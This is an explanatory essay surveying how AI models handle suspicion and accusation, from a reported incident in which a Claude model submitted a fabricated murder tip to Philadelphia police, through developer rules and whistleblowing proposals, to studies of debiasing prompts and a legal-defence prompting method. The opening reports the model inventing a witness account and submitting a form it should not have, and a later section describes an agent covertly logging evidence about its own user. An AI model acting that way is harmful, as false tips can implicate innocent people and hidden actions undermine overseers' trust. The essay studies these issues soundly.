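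The model had seen nobody, and CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the page contained no description for anyone to match. The model therefore fabricated the tip rather than drawing a mistaken inference. Unlike a reviewer who reasons badly from three real payments and suspects the supplier, Haiku had no suspicious facts to reason from and no suspect in mind. It seems to have written what a witness would plausibly put in such a form. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. This also suggests a problem with completing forms more than a tendency to accuse people.

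This distinction affects how to prevent such reports. Asking a model to consider innocent explanations might help the reviewer, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the model wasn't explaining anything. A rule against submitting forms would have helped. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not form submissions in general.

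A tip about a person seen near a murder could lead detectives to someone innocent, whether its author invented it or misinterpreted something real. In this case, a spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the law refers to "a person". The article also describes the tip as the first known case of a model apparently trying to give the authorities false information of this kind.

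### Developers' rules on reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to take enforcement into their own hands. Lynch and colleagues note that the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, prohibits "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. If a user asks for help with a crime, the model should refuse.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and priorities the company wants its models to have, warns that current models can do harm because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or "limited understanding of context". It therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It also warns that a model may persuade itself to take an unusual action through a series of plausible steps. If Claude thinks it should depart from what its users want, the constitution asks it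 to prefer "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

Confidence is a poor safeguard because, as the 83% reviewer illustrates, someone who has overlooked an innocent explanation can't tell that their probability is too high. A rule that forbids outside reports at any probability doesn't rely on the agent to notice what it has missed. The agent can still raise its concern with the user, who may know about the instalment contract.

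The constitution also asks Claude to act as a conscientious objector towards illegitimate uses of power, which include hiding important risks from the public or regulators. For this reason, Lynch and colleagues consider the constitution ambiguous in the case of the AI company that misreported its safety results. But an objector can refuse to take part without contacting anyone outside, and the advice to choose the most cautious action favours that reading.

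These rules have a drawback when the agent's suspicion is correct. If Marcus's agent only refuses, he can alter the records himself and the investors may never find out. *I must delete the evidence* grades an agent that merely refuses as "neutral" and gives its best grade only to one that tries to get help for the employee. When someone may be in physical danger, missing a real case could do so much harm that the threshold for calling for help should be very low, as it is for a medical emergency.

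### The case for letting models report

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for reporting within AI companies, where agents already write code, read internal messages and monitor other systems. As agents take over more of this work, employees may no longer understand it well enough to notice misconduct. An agent might be the only witness when, for example, a researcher gives an outside account access to an unreleased model and switches off the alerts. If that researcher is also the agent's user, telling the user would be useless.

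People who do notice misconduct also have strong reasons to keep quiet. In Beri and Baker's (2026) study of human whistleblowing cases, four of the whistleblowers (13%) had received death threats. Models don't face the same threats to a career or family.

Unlike the models in SnitchBench, the agents proposed in *AIs as Whistleblowers* would report through a channel that the company had set up and trained them to use. An agent would consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that only an employee has, and whether it can investigate without alerting a culprit. In one example, an agent sees that somebody has changed a safety test to skip three cases, explaining that they were unreliable. This could be sabotage, but the agent finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that an earlier record documents the problem, and that better tests have replaced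 the old ones. It records its findings and reports nobody. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes an immediate report as the wrong response.

In that example, the agent thinks of an innocent explanation, works out what the records would contain if it were true, and checks them. The supplier's reviewer skipped these steps. Such a channel also makes a false report less harmful, because a person reviews it before anyone faces an accusation. If the review reduced the harm of a false report from four times that of a missed case to a quarter of it, the threshold for reporting would fall from 80% to 20%. The 49% suspicion about a supplier without a contract would then justify a report, but a 9% suspicion still would not.

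A low threshold for reporting works only while reviewers can keep up. The essay itself warns that agents with little context and poor calibration could produce so many false reports that the true ones get lost. In the invented company, an agent that reported every account with the payment pattern would give reviewers about ten innocent suppliers for every guilty one, and after ten false reports in a row they may stop reading carefully. Someone could also plant evidence to get a colleague reported. The essay calls for testing how reliable such reports are before anyone gives them much weight, and those tests would need innocent cases as well as guilty ones.

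There is outside pressure for models to report sooner. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that once police and legislators know a model can inform on its users, they will insist that it does. They would hear about the crimes a model didn't report, while many of the people it wrongly reported might never learn why they had come under suspicion.

The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what the agent should tell the person it suspects. In another example from *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a user has asked an agent in three earlier sessions to leave a failed test out of an incident report, to soften a document's account of a model's dangerous behaviour, and to prepare points for an audit that contradict internal data. Under the proposal, the agent should finish its current task, record the evidence where the user can't see it, and avoid any sign of suspicion. This keeps a guilty user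 from destroying evidence, but it also means the agent never asks for an explanation. An innocent user might have been able to explain at once that the test was faulty and that the internal data had since been corrected.

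## Considering the opposite: experiments on people and general prompts for models

An agent that has to hide its suspicion can't ask the suspect for an explanation, but it can try to think of one itself. Psychologists have studied this remedy in people since the 1980s under the name "considering the opposite", which means looking for reasons one's current conclusion could be wrong. The medical safety prompt, by comparison, included instructions on when to abstain but not on what to think about first.

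The hypothesis is that people become too confident because they tend to remember facts that fit what they already suspect, for example that the supplier is splitting invoices. Listing reasons against the suspicion brings other facts and explanations to mind, which people then give some weight. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied this idea to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Seeing the number makes facts that agree with it easier to recall, and arguing against it compensates by making other facts easier to recall too.

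### Experiments on people

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran the founding experiments, with 150 participants. One examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue when they already hold a view, and the other examined how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study as highly if its results had gone the other way. They gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

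In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did. The instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them probably doesn't explain the difference. People who interpret evidence in favour of their own view may already believe they are being fair, in which case telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

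In three experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one possible outcome of an event or two, and then to judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced bias even when the second was not the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities. The reduction was larger when the second outcome seemed plausible.

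This has a drawback for accusations, because an alternative can be plausible without being innocent. A reviewer who thinks the supplier split the invoices might consider that a purchasing clerk split them instead. This should make the reviewer less sure of the supplier's guilt, but it replaces one suspect with another. The reviewer may need to be asked directly for explanations in which nobody did wrong before thinking of the instalment contract.

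Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth tested whether considering the opposite reduces bias about criminal suspects, in experiments that O'Brien published in 2009. The Overcoming Bias post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes the design. The researchers asked people halfway through a police file about a murder who they thought had done it, and nearly everyone named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect appeared in the second half, but readers still tended to suspect the person they had named. In a further experiment, also asking for reasons that person might be innocent reduced the bias.

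This is the experiment on people that most resembles a model reading a long file and settling on a suspect early. But the stronger suspect appeared second, so any doubt about the first was an improvement. The experiment can't measure how often the same exercise would lead investigators to drop a first suspect who was guilty.

A conference poster by the Innocence Project (2017), an organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, lists O'Brien's remedy among ways to prevent tunnel vision. According to the poster, most studies demonstrate the bias and few test a remedy. In *What happened and what proves you wrong*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested brief instructions for police investigations. The instructions asked people to reconstruct events from the evidence and to look for facts that would refute their hypothesis. Reasoning improved, but the researchers leave open whether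 investigations would reach more accurate outcomes.

### When looking for alternatives backfires

Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that considering alternatives can strengthen the belief it is meant to weaken. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as inevitable once one knows it happened. People who had to list ten ways the event could have turned out differently found this hard, and they showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two. The people listing ten seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

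The explanation draws on earlier work by Schwarz and colleagues. *CogBias* cites this work for the finding that people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are. Someone who easily thinks of two innocent explanations for the supplier's payments may therefore become less suspicious, while someone who struggles to think of ten may become more suspicious, despite having a longer list.

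Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method for comparing explanations, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, formerly of the CIA, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

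In the supplier's case, the three payments of $9,800 would be consistent with both invoice-splitting and an instalment contract. The table would show that the payments don't distinguish between the two, and that the analyst needs to find out whether the director approved the full price. But the method has no column for an explanation the analyst hasn't thought of. The marks also don't account for how common fraud is, and weak and strong evidence can get the same mark.

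Tests of the method have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues object that most research on confirmation bias uses abstract tasks with only a few pieces of evidence, unlike real investigations. They tested the method on a more complex case and, in results published in 2008, found that it reduced the bias only in people without professional experience as analysts. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. A language model might follow the steps more faithfully, but that would not add a hypothesis that had been left out of the comparison.

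### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried one of the simplest prompts of this kind on ChatGPT-4o. After the model answered a question, he asked it, "Could you be wrong?" He gives three examples, ran each more than ten times, and reports consistent results.

In one example, the model had to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "business" to John. After the follow-up question, it said that its answer had followed gender stereotypes. In another example, an exam question asked about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented. The model chose one of the patients described, although it could have chosen "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up, it wrote that the disease appeared to be fictional. The last example concerned the claim that too much choice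 makes people less satisfied. The model's first answer left out a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. After the follow-up, it mentioned the controversy.

In all three cases, the model had relevant information that it left out of its first answer. A model might omit an innocent explanation in the same way. If so, asking whether the accusation could be wrong would be an easy way to elicit it.

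The demonstration doesn't show that the prompt improves judgment, however. Hills reports no accuracy scores and no comparison with cases where the model's first answer was correct. Almost any answer could be wrong, so a model that replied yes every time would do well in all three examples. A useful prompt would have to produce stronger objections to bad answers than to good ones.

A model may also treat the question as criticism and abandon its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer, whether or not they could see that answer. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. If a manager asks whether the supplier could be innocent, a model might withdraw its accusation because of who asked, even if the files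 contain good evidence of fraud.

The same study found no confirmation bias, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues found that models mostly choose tests that fit their guess. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different behaviour. A model can fail to look for contrary evidence by itself and still overreact when someone else supplies it.

### Confidence in a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how a similar prompt affects a model's confidence. Ten models debated each other on six policy questions, with three rounds per debate. After each speech, the models privately stated their probability of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' probabilities should average 50%.

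The models' average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% as they heard the other side's arguments, perhaps because each model spent the debate arguing for its own side. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished above 75%. A model that has to write up the case against the supplier might become more confident in the same way.

The researchers also tried several ways of restraining this rise.

| Condition | Confidence at the start | Rise by the end (points) |
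|---|---|---|
| Different models debate | 72.9% | 10.3 |
| A model debates a copy of itself | 64.1% | 11.1 |
| Prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 3.1 |
| Prompt to reason from a third-person perspective | 71.0% | 5.7 |
| Model believes its opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 6.7 |
| Model knows that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 7.1 |

The prompt to consider why the opponent could win also told the model to consider why it would win itself. This prompt reduced the rise in confidence more than anything else the researchers tried, but the models still finished at 70.1%, about 20 points too high on average. Models told that their chance was 50% finished at 57.1%, much closer to the truth, even though their confidence rose more. Here, a correct starting probability helped more than arguments for the other side. An accusation rarely comes with such an exact figure,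 but a rough estimate of how common fraud is among suppliers could help in a similar way.

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably establish who had won each debate, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. So the experiment shows that the prompt made the models less overconfident on average, but it doesn't show that the prompt made them better at telling a winning case from a losing one.

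### Lower confidence and better judgment

The supplier example shows why this difference matters. The reviewer who overlooked instalment contracts put the probability of fraud at 83% for every account with the payment pattern. If a prompt makes this reviewer think of instalments, the estimate falls to 9%, which is correct. Now suppose another reviewer puts the probability at 83% because the contract looks forged, and is right. If the same prompt lowers this estimate to 9%, the reviewer's judgment has become much worse. A study that recorded only the fall in confidence would count both cases as successes.

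Lowering the estimate to 9% is correct, but it doesn't help identify the guilty suppliers. The estimate falls equally for all 545 accounts with the pattern, of which 50 are fraudulent and 495 are innocent. A reviewer who reports accounts with estimates above 80% would have reported all 545 before the prompt and would report none afterwards. This prevents 495 false accusations, but the 50 guilty suppliers go unreported unless the reviewer then looks for the contracts. A reviewer who has thought of the innocent explanation knows to look for them, and that search separates the guilty suppliers from the innocent ones.

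A test of whether a prompt improves judgment therefore needs cases with known answers. Jhaveri and colleagues' rule-discovery games each have a correct rule, and prompts developed for people helped the reasoning models find it. After training on the tests that one of these prompts produced, models also did better at correcting their own mathematics and at the Blicket test, which involves working out which objects set off a machine. This makes it less likely that they had only learned a trick for number games. But in these tasks a model can check its idea against clear feedback, which a company's files may not provide.

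### Instructions to be careful

*CogBias* tested general debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B across four families of bias. For decisions under uncertainty, the instruction was to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and evaluate all the options fairly. This resembles the instruction to be fair in Lord and colleagues' experiments, which reduced people's bias less than the instruction to consider the opposite. The *CogBias* instruction didn't include considering the opposite, and the benchmark didn't cover confirmation bias.

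The results depended on the kind of bias. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on biases in decisions and probability judgments. It hardly changed on biases caused by how information is presented, and it rose by 5.9 points on social stereotypes. A score for not favouring answers because of their position in a list rose by 40.5 points.

That last improvement is hard to interpret because the version with the instruction also changed the order of the options. A model that always chose "get better" because of its content would seem to favour the first option when "get better" came first, and this apparent bias would shrink when the order changed.

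The average for decisions also combines biases with very different accuracy. The table shows six of the 30 biases in that family, with accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own group | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Explaining conduct by character instead of circumstances | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| Being swayed by how a choice is worded | 17.7% | 24.3% |
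| Giving too much weight to negative information | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Letting an overall impression colour particular judgments | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Overvaluing immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% |

Several of these biases could affect an accusation. A model that explains conduct by character may decide that the supplier is dishonest before looking for a contract. The instruction reduced this bias slightly, but it made models worse at handling negative information and overall impressions. Those errors could also lead a model to infer fraud from three odd payments.

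These scores measure a model's consistency more than the truth of its answers. The researchers added a detail meant to bias the model, such as a rival company's recent failure, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the one the model gave without that detail, though a reader might reasonably take a rival's failure into account. The instruction could also have lowered the score by changing the models' answers for reasons unrelated to the bias.

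The stereotype questions are closer to suspicion. One mentions a British friend and a Japanese friend at a gathering and asks which of them is a rude guest. Nothing in the text answers this, so the right response is that one can't tell. The instruction was to use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if unsure. It helped, which is encouraging because a model reviewing the supplier's ledger also needs to recognise when the facts don't settle the question. But the accuracy score for these questions counts only whether a model declines to guess, so a model that answered "Unknown" to everything would get full marks. The gain doesn't show whether the models would still name the rude guest when the text identified one.

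### Several estimates from the same model

Another approach is to average several estimates. Hills describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which people answered a factual question, considered how their answer might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining the first answer with a second one given without that step.

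Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this in which a model gives five estimates and a weight for each in one response. Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, some comparing this format with a single direct answer. Eleven tests showed an effect that remained after allowing for missing answers. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was a deterioration.

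In that test, the prompt told the model how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was close to 100%. When asked for five estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b gave answers about 10 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's were about 4 points closer. Asking for five estimates may encourage a model to vary them, and when the truth is at the top of the scale, any variation lowers the average. Similarly, if a signed contract clears the supplier, five varied estimates could leave some suspicion that the evidence no longer supports.

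The effect on anchoring also differed between models. Jhang showed the models random numbers before asking for an estimate, and measured how much the numbers shifted the estimates on an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimate moves in full proportion to the number. With five estimates, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. These averages were descriptive and not among the study's confirmed results.

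One example suggests why asking for more estimates may add little. A prompt described Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked once, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The five estimates differ, but nothing suggests that any of them came from a different view of Tomasz. A model could likewise give five estimates of the probability of fraud without considering instalment contracts in any of them.

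In later tests of probability problems, breaking the calculation into short steps brought errors close to zero, while asking for additional estimates and weights increased errors. This fits the earlier finding that models chose well between two faults when they were given each fault's predictions. It may therefore be more useful to ask a model how common fraud is and how often honest suppliers send such invoices than to ask for its opinion five times.

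### Whether a model can find alternatives hard to think of

Given Sanna and colleagues' finding, a long list of innocent explanations might also make a model more suspicious. In people, the effect depends on noticing that the list is hard to write and drawing a conclusion from that. Whether or not a model experiences anything, it has no separate memory of having struggled. A standard language model computes each next word from the text so far, so it would compute the same probabilities for what comes next whether it had written ten explanations itself or a person had typed them into the same place in the conversation.

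The contents of the list could still cause the same outcome. A model that has to give ten innocent explanations for the supplier's payments might start with an instalment contract and a monthly retainer, and end with a supplier who is superstitious about five-digit numbers. Asking for variety also made each hypothesis worse in the system that matched facts to a classification scheme. The weak explanations at the end may make innocence as a whole look far-fetched when the model judges the case. That would be a mistake under Bayes' rule, because adding a superstitious supplier barely raises the probability that an innocent account would show these payments, but doesn't reduce what instalment contracts contribute to that probability.

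An experiment could separate the effect of the list's length from the effect of its quality. Researchers would ask a model for either two or ten innocent explanations of the same file, then for the probability of wrongdoing. In other conversations, they would supply two good explanations, ten good ones, or two good ones followed by eight weak ones. If only the weak explanations raised the probability, a prompt could avoid the problem by asking for as many plausible explanations as the model can find, rather than a set number.

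## Arguing for innocence before a verdict: effects on both kinds of error

A model asked to consider the opposite can comply with a sentence or two without changing its conclusion. In court, a defence lawyer has the job of arguing for the accused, so the judge doesn't have to think of everything in their favour alone. Jeong and Lee built a similar arrangement called OBJECTION, in which a model judges a case, argues for the defendant under a second prompt, and then judges again. They tested it on both guilty and innocent defendants, so their results show how many false convictions the defence prevents and how many guilty defendants it gets acquitted.

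### How the defence works

The model first lists who acted, what they did, whom or what the act affected, and what they knew or intended. It then works through the three legal stages in order: offence, justification and responsibility. Each stage has three steps.

1. The model judges the stage from the facts and gives its grounds.
2. A new prompt tells the model that it is a defence lawyer. It reads the judgment and writes objections that cite the facts, or answers "No Objection".
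3. A third prompt presents the first judgment as the prosecution's and the objections as the defence's. The model adopts only the defence points that agree with the facts, then gives its final answer for the stage.

If any stage clears the defendant, the procedure ends with an acquittal.

In one Korean case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him, and cut him. Someone took the knife away. The defendant then called the police twice while holding the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, and the man died. The model first judged that the defendant had used excessive force, because the danger had passed. The defence replied that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill him, and that the hold lasted ten minutes because the police took that long to arrive. The model then found the act justified.

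The defence added no new facts, but it drew attention to some that the first judgment had neglected. It also included the claim that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the man. The facts don't establish this, since a third person may have been there to help.

The defence prompts call for innocent explanations such as self-defence, which accounts for the injury without the defendant having done wrong. But they also call for signs of insanity, evidence that the defendant abandoned the crime halfway, and any doubt about the offence. A change of verdict therefore doesn't show that an innocent explanation caused it.

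### Results on rewritten cases

Jeong and Lee took two of their three sets of cases, CAIL and ELAM, from *Beyond Guilt*. All the original cases had ended in a conviction, so the researchers had a language model rewrite half of them to make the defendant innocent. For example, the crime of deforestation requires at least 10 cubic metres of felled timber, so a rewritten case might mention only 3. Five legal annotators then checked samples of the rewritten cases and corrected them.

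The table shows results on CAIL for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The first two rows reuse prompts from Jeong and Lee's four-prompt comparison. In the last row, a general critic replaces the defence lawyer.

| Method | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29.64% | 70.36% |
| Fact extraction and three stages | 53.21% | 3.93% |
| The same with the defence | 10.71% | 33.93% |
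| OBJECTION with a general critic | 55.71% | 5.71% |

The published percentages fit a test of 280 innocent and 280 guilty defendants. If those were the numbers, adding the defence prevented 119 wrongful convictions and caused 84 wrongful acquittals. Fact extraction and three stages is a fairer baseline for judging this trade-off than the plain prompt, whose verdicts carried no information about who was guilty.

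The critic also made the model reconsider its judgment but was not told to take the defendant's side, and the model still convicted more than half of the innocent defendants. Self-Refine, an existing method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, did little better, with a false guilty rate of 49.29%. The reduction in false convictions therefore came from the instruction to argue for the defendant rather than from reconsideration alone, though the instruction could have worked in two ways.

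### Better discrimination or a higher threshold

The defence may have helped the model tell innocent defendants from guilty ones, or it may have made the model more reluctant to convict anyone. *PROSE* warns that such general reluctance can lower the false guilty rate.

A measure called d-prime, written d′, separates these two effects. Suppose the model forms an impression of how guilty each defendant looks and convicts when that impression passes a threshold. The impressions of innocent defendants form one bell curve, and those of guilty defendants form another of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves d′ the same. It is calculated as

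d′ = *z*(share of guilty defendants convicted) − *z*(share of innocent defendants convicted)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means that the verdicts don't separate the guilty from the innocent at all. With a d′ of 2, a threshold halfway between the two curves gives error rates of about 16% each.

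On CAIL without the defence, Qwen convicted 96.07% of guilty defendants and 53.21% of innocent ones, so d′ is 1.759 − 0.081, or about 1.68. With the defence, it convicted 66.07% of the guilty and 10.71% of the innocent, so d′ is 0.414 − (−1.242), or about 1.66. With 280 cases of each kind, either value could be off by about 0.3, so the two are practically the same.

A higher threshold could therefore explain the whole improvement in the false guilty rate. Without a defence, a model with a d′ of 1.68 could reduce its false guilty rate to 10.71% by raising its threshold, and would then acquit about 33% of guilty defendants, compared with the 34% that Qwen acquitted with the defence. A threshold halfway between the curves would have made both error rates about 20% and produced fewer total mistakes than OBJECTION did.

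Changing a threshold also takes less computation than adding a defence. OBJECTION needed about seven calls to the model per case and took twice as long as the version without a defence. But a developer needs access to the probabilities the model gives to the two verdicts to move the threshold directly, while anyone can add a defence prompt.

Most of the other models show the same trade-off between the two kinds of error, and for some it is worse. The table compares fact extraction and three stages with the full OBJECTION procedure. The d′ values are calculated from the published error rates.

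| Cases and model | False guilty rate, without → with defence | False not-guilty rate, without → with defence | d′, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL, Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.2% → 10.7% | 3.9% → 33.9% | 1.68 → 1.66 |
| CAIL, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4% → 40.4% | 2.5% → 18.6% | 1.70 → 1.14 |
| CAIL, Gemma 2 9B | 57.5% → 26.4% | 1.1% → 9.3% | 2.11 → 1.95 |
| ELAM, Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.4% → 23.2% | 5.6% → 21.6% | 1.43 → 1.52 |
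| ELAM, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% → 41.6% | 0.4% → 22.0% | 2.29 → 0.98 |
| ELAM, Gemma 2 9B | 66.0% → 36.6% | 0.0% → 2.0% | about 2.5 → 2.4 |

The first value for Gemma on ELAM is approximate because the calculation counts half an error instead of none. Without this adjustment, *z* would be infinite, because Gemma convicted every guilty defendant.

The defence raised d′ only for Qwen on ELAM, and only slightly. Llama became clearly worse at separating the two groups. Some of the drops in d′ may come from assuming that the two bell curves have the same width. If a model's impressions of guilty defendants vary less than its impressions of innocent ones, d′ will fall as the threshold rises, even if the model's judgment hasn't changed. The table therefore gives little sign of better discrimination, but it doesn't prove that the defence made judgment worse.

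### Removing or softening the defence

Jeong and Lee also removed the defence from the complete OBJECTION procedure and ran the rest with Qwen. The results for the two sets of cases conflict. Without the defence, the false guilty rate on ELAM was 38.8% and the false not-guilty rate was 2.0%, which gives a d′ of 2.34. Adding the defence lowered d′ to 1.52. On CAIL, adding the defence raised d′ from 0.91 to 1.66.

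The CAIL result is hard to interpret because two similar procedures, both without a defence, gave very different error rates. With the defence removed, Qwen wrongly convicted 27.9% of innocent defendants and wrongly acquitted 37.1% of guilty ones. With the prompt that used fact extraction and three stages, the rates were 53.2% and 3.9%. Jeong and Lee don't explain the difference. Whether the defence seems to improve discrimination on CAIL depends on which of the two procedures is the baseline.

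Jeong and Lee conclude from the ELAM result that the defence moves the decision boundary, "making verdicts fairer rather than sharper". They call it a counterweight to the model's bias toward guilty verdicts and say it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. Their conclusion fits the calculations for the rewritten cases.

Arguing for innocence can make a model acquit too many guilty defendants. Jeong and Lee fine-tuned a Qwen model with the method from *Beyond Guilt*, so it had already learned to recognise the rewritten innocent cases. When they added the defence to this model, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants on ELAM and 98.9% on CAIL. The ordinary Qwen model also did poorly with the defence but without the three legal stages. It convicted 34.8% of innocent defendants and 32.0% of guilty ones on ELAM, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart.

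A softer defence prompt did better on the rewritten cases. With it, Qwen's false guilty rate was 31.1% on CAIL and 31.6% on ELAM. Jeong and Lee don't report its false not-guilty rates, but their F1 scores for guilty verdicts imply rates of about 7% and 5%. That would make d′ about 2.0 on CAIL and 2.2 on ELAM, higher than with the full defence on both. If these estimates from rounded scores are right, the softer prompt spared about 22 of every 100 innocent defendants on CAIL and freed only about three more of every 100 guilty ones.

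One possible reason is that a milder lawyer drops weak objections. A model that must defend every defendant may produce poor arguments for the guilty ones, and the judging prompt may accept some of them. Jeong and Lee didn't test this.

### Real acquittals from Korean courts

Rewritten innocent cases can contain artificial cues, as Jeong and Lee warn. In one of their examples, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off the building, and then leaves and locks the door. Jeong and Lee therefore collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including 2,121 acquittals.

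| Model | False guilty rate, without → with defence | False not-guilty rate, without → with defence | d′, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% → 16.69% | 9.99% → 31.29% | 0.27 → 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.73% → 46.39% | 45.08% → 19.05% | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.19% → 29.89% | 1.16% → 36.10% | 0.98 → 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.71% → 58.46% | not reported | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75% → 61.95% | not reported | – |

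The paper's abstract gives the improvement as a fall from 82.93% to 16.69% in the share of innocent defendants convicted. The first figure comes from the fine-tuned Qwen model, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of adding a defence. That model is also an odd baseline, because it was more likely to convict an innocent defendant than a guilty one. It convicted only 49.88% of the guilty defendants in the Korean cases.

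Qwen's false guilty rate fell just as much in the like-for-like comparison, from 84.49% to 16.69%, but here a higher threshold for conviction can't explain the whole change. If Qwen had reached 16.69% by raising its threshold alone, it would have acquitted about 76% of the guilty defendants. It acquitted 31%, so the procedure did help it tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

The defence may not be the cause of this improvement. Jeong and Lee also tested Debate-Feedback, in which several copies of the model discuss a case but none is assigned to defend the accused. With this method, Qwen convicted 42.95% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 5.34% of the guilty ones, for a d′ of 1.79. The debate separated guilty from innocent better than the defence did, even though its false guilty rate was much higher. For Qwen, much of the improvement may come from any procedure that makes the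 model discuss the case at length. With Llama and Gemma, however, d′ was higher with the defence than with the debate.

The defence made Llama convict more innocent defendants, but also far more guilty ones, and d′ doubled. The false guilty rate alone doesn't show this improvement. Llama had previously acquitted nearly half the guilty defendants, so it had less bias towards guilt to correct. A weak defence may also have increased its confidence in guilt, much as people who struggle to think of alternatives can become more confident in their first belief. Or judging each stage twice may have corrected some careless acquittals. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

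The defence lowered GPT-4.1-mini's false guilty rate from 40.36% to 21.43% on CAIL but barely changed it on the Korean cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false guilty rate fell on both sets, but it still convicted 62% of the innocent Korean defendants. Without the false not-guilty rates, we can't tell whether the defence made either model better at distinguishing guilty defendants from innocent ones. Both models date from 2025, and the paper reports no results for newer ones.

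Jeong and Lee found the Korean acquittals by searching the courts' reasoning for terms such as "lack of proof" and "self-defence", and added guilty verdicts to measure both kinds of error. If the two groups of texts also differ in subject or wording, a model could separate them partly by those differences. The case descriptions also come from prosecutors' charges. When a court acquits because the prosecution didn't prove its allegations, a description that states them as facts may contain no sign that they were unproven.

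### Acquittals that contradict their own reasoning

With the defence, Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants in the Korean cases. Of these acquittals, 370 came at the first stage, which tests whether the facts amount to an offence. In about 68% of the 370, Qwen treated every part of the offence as satisfied in its written reasoning but still gave the verdict "NO".

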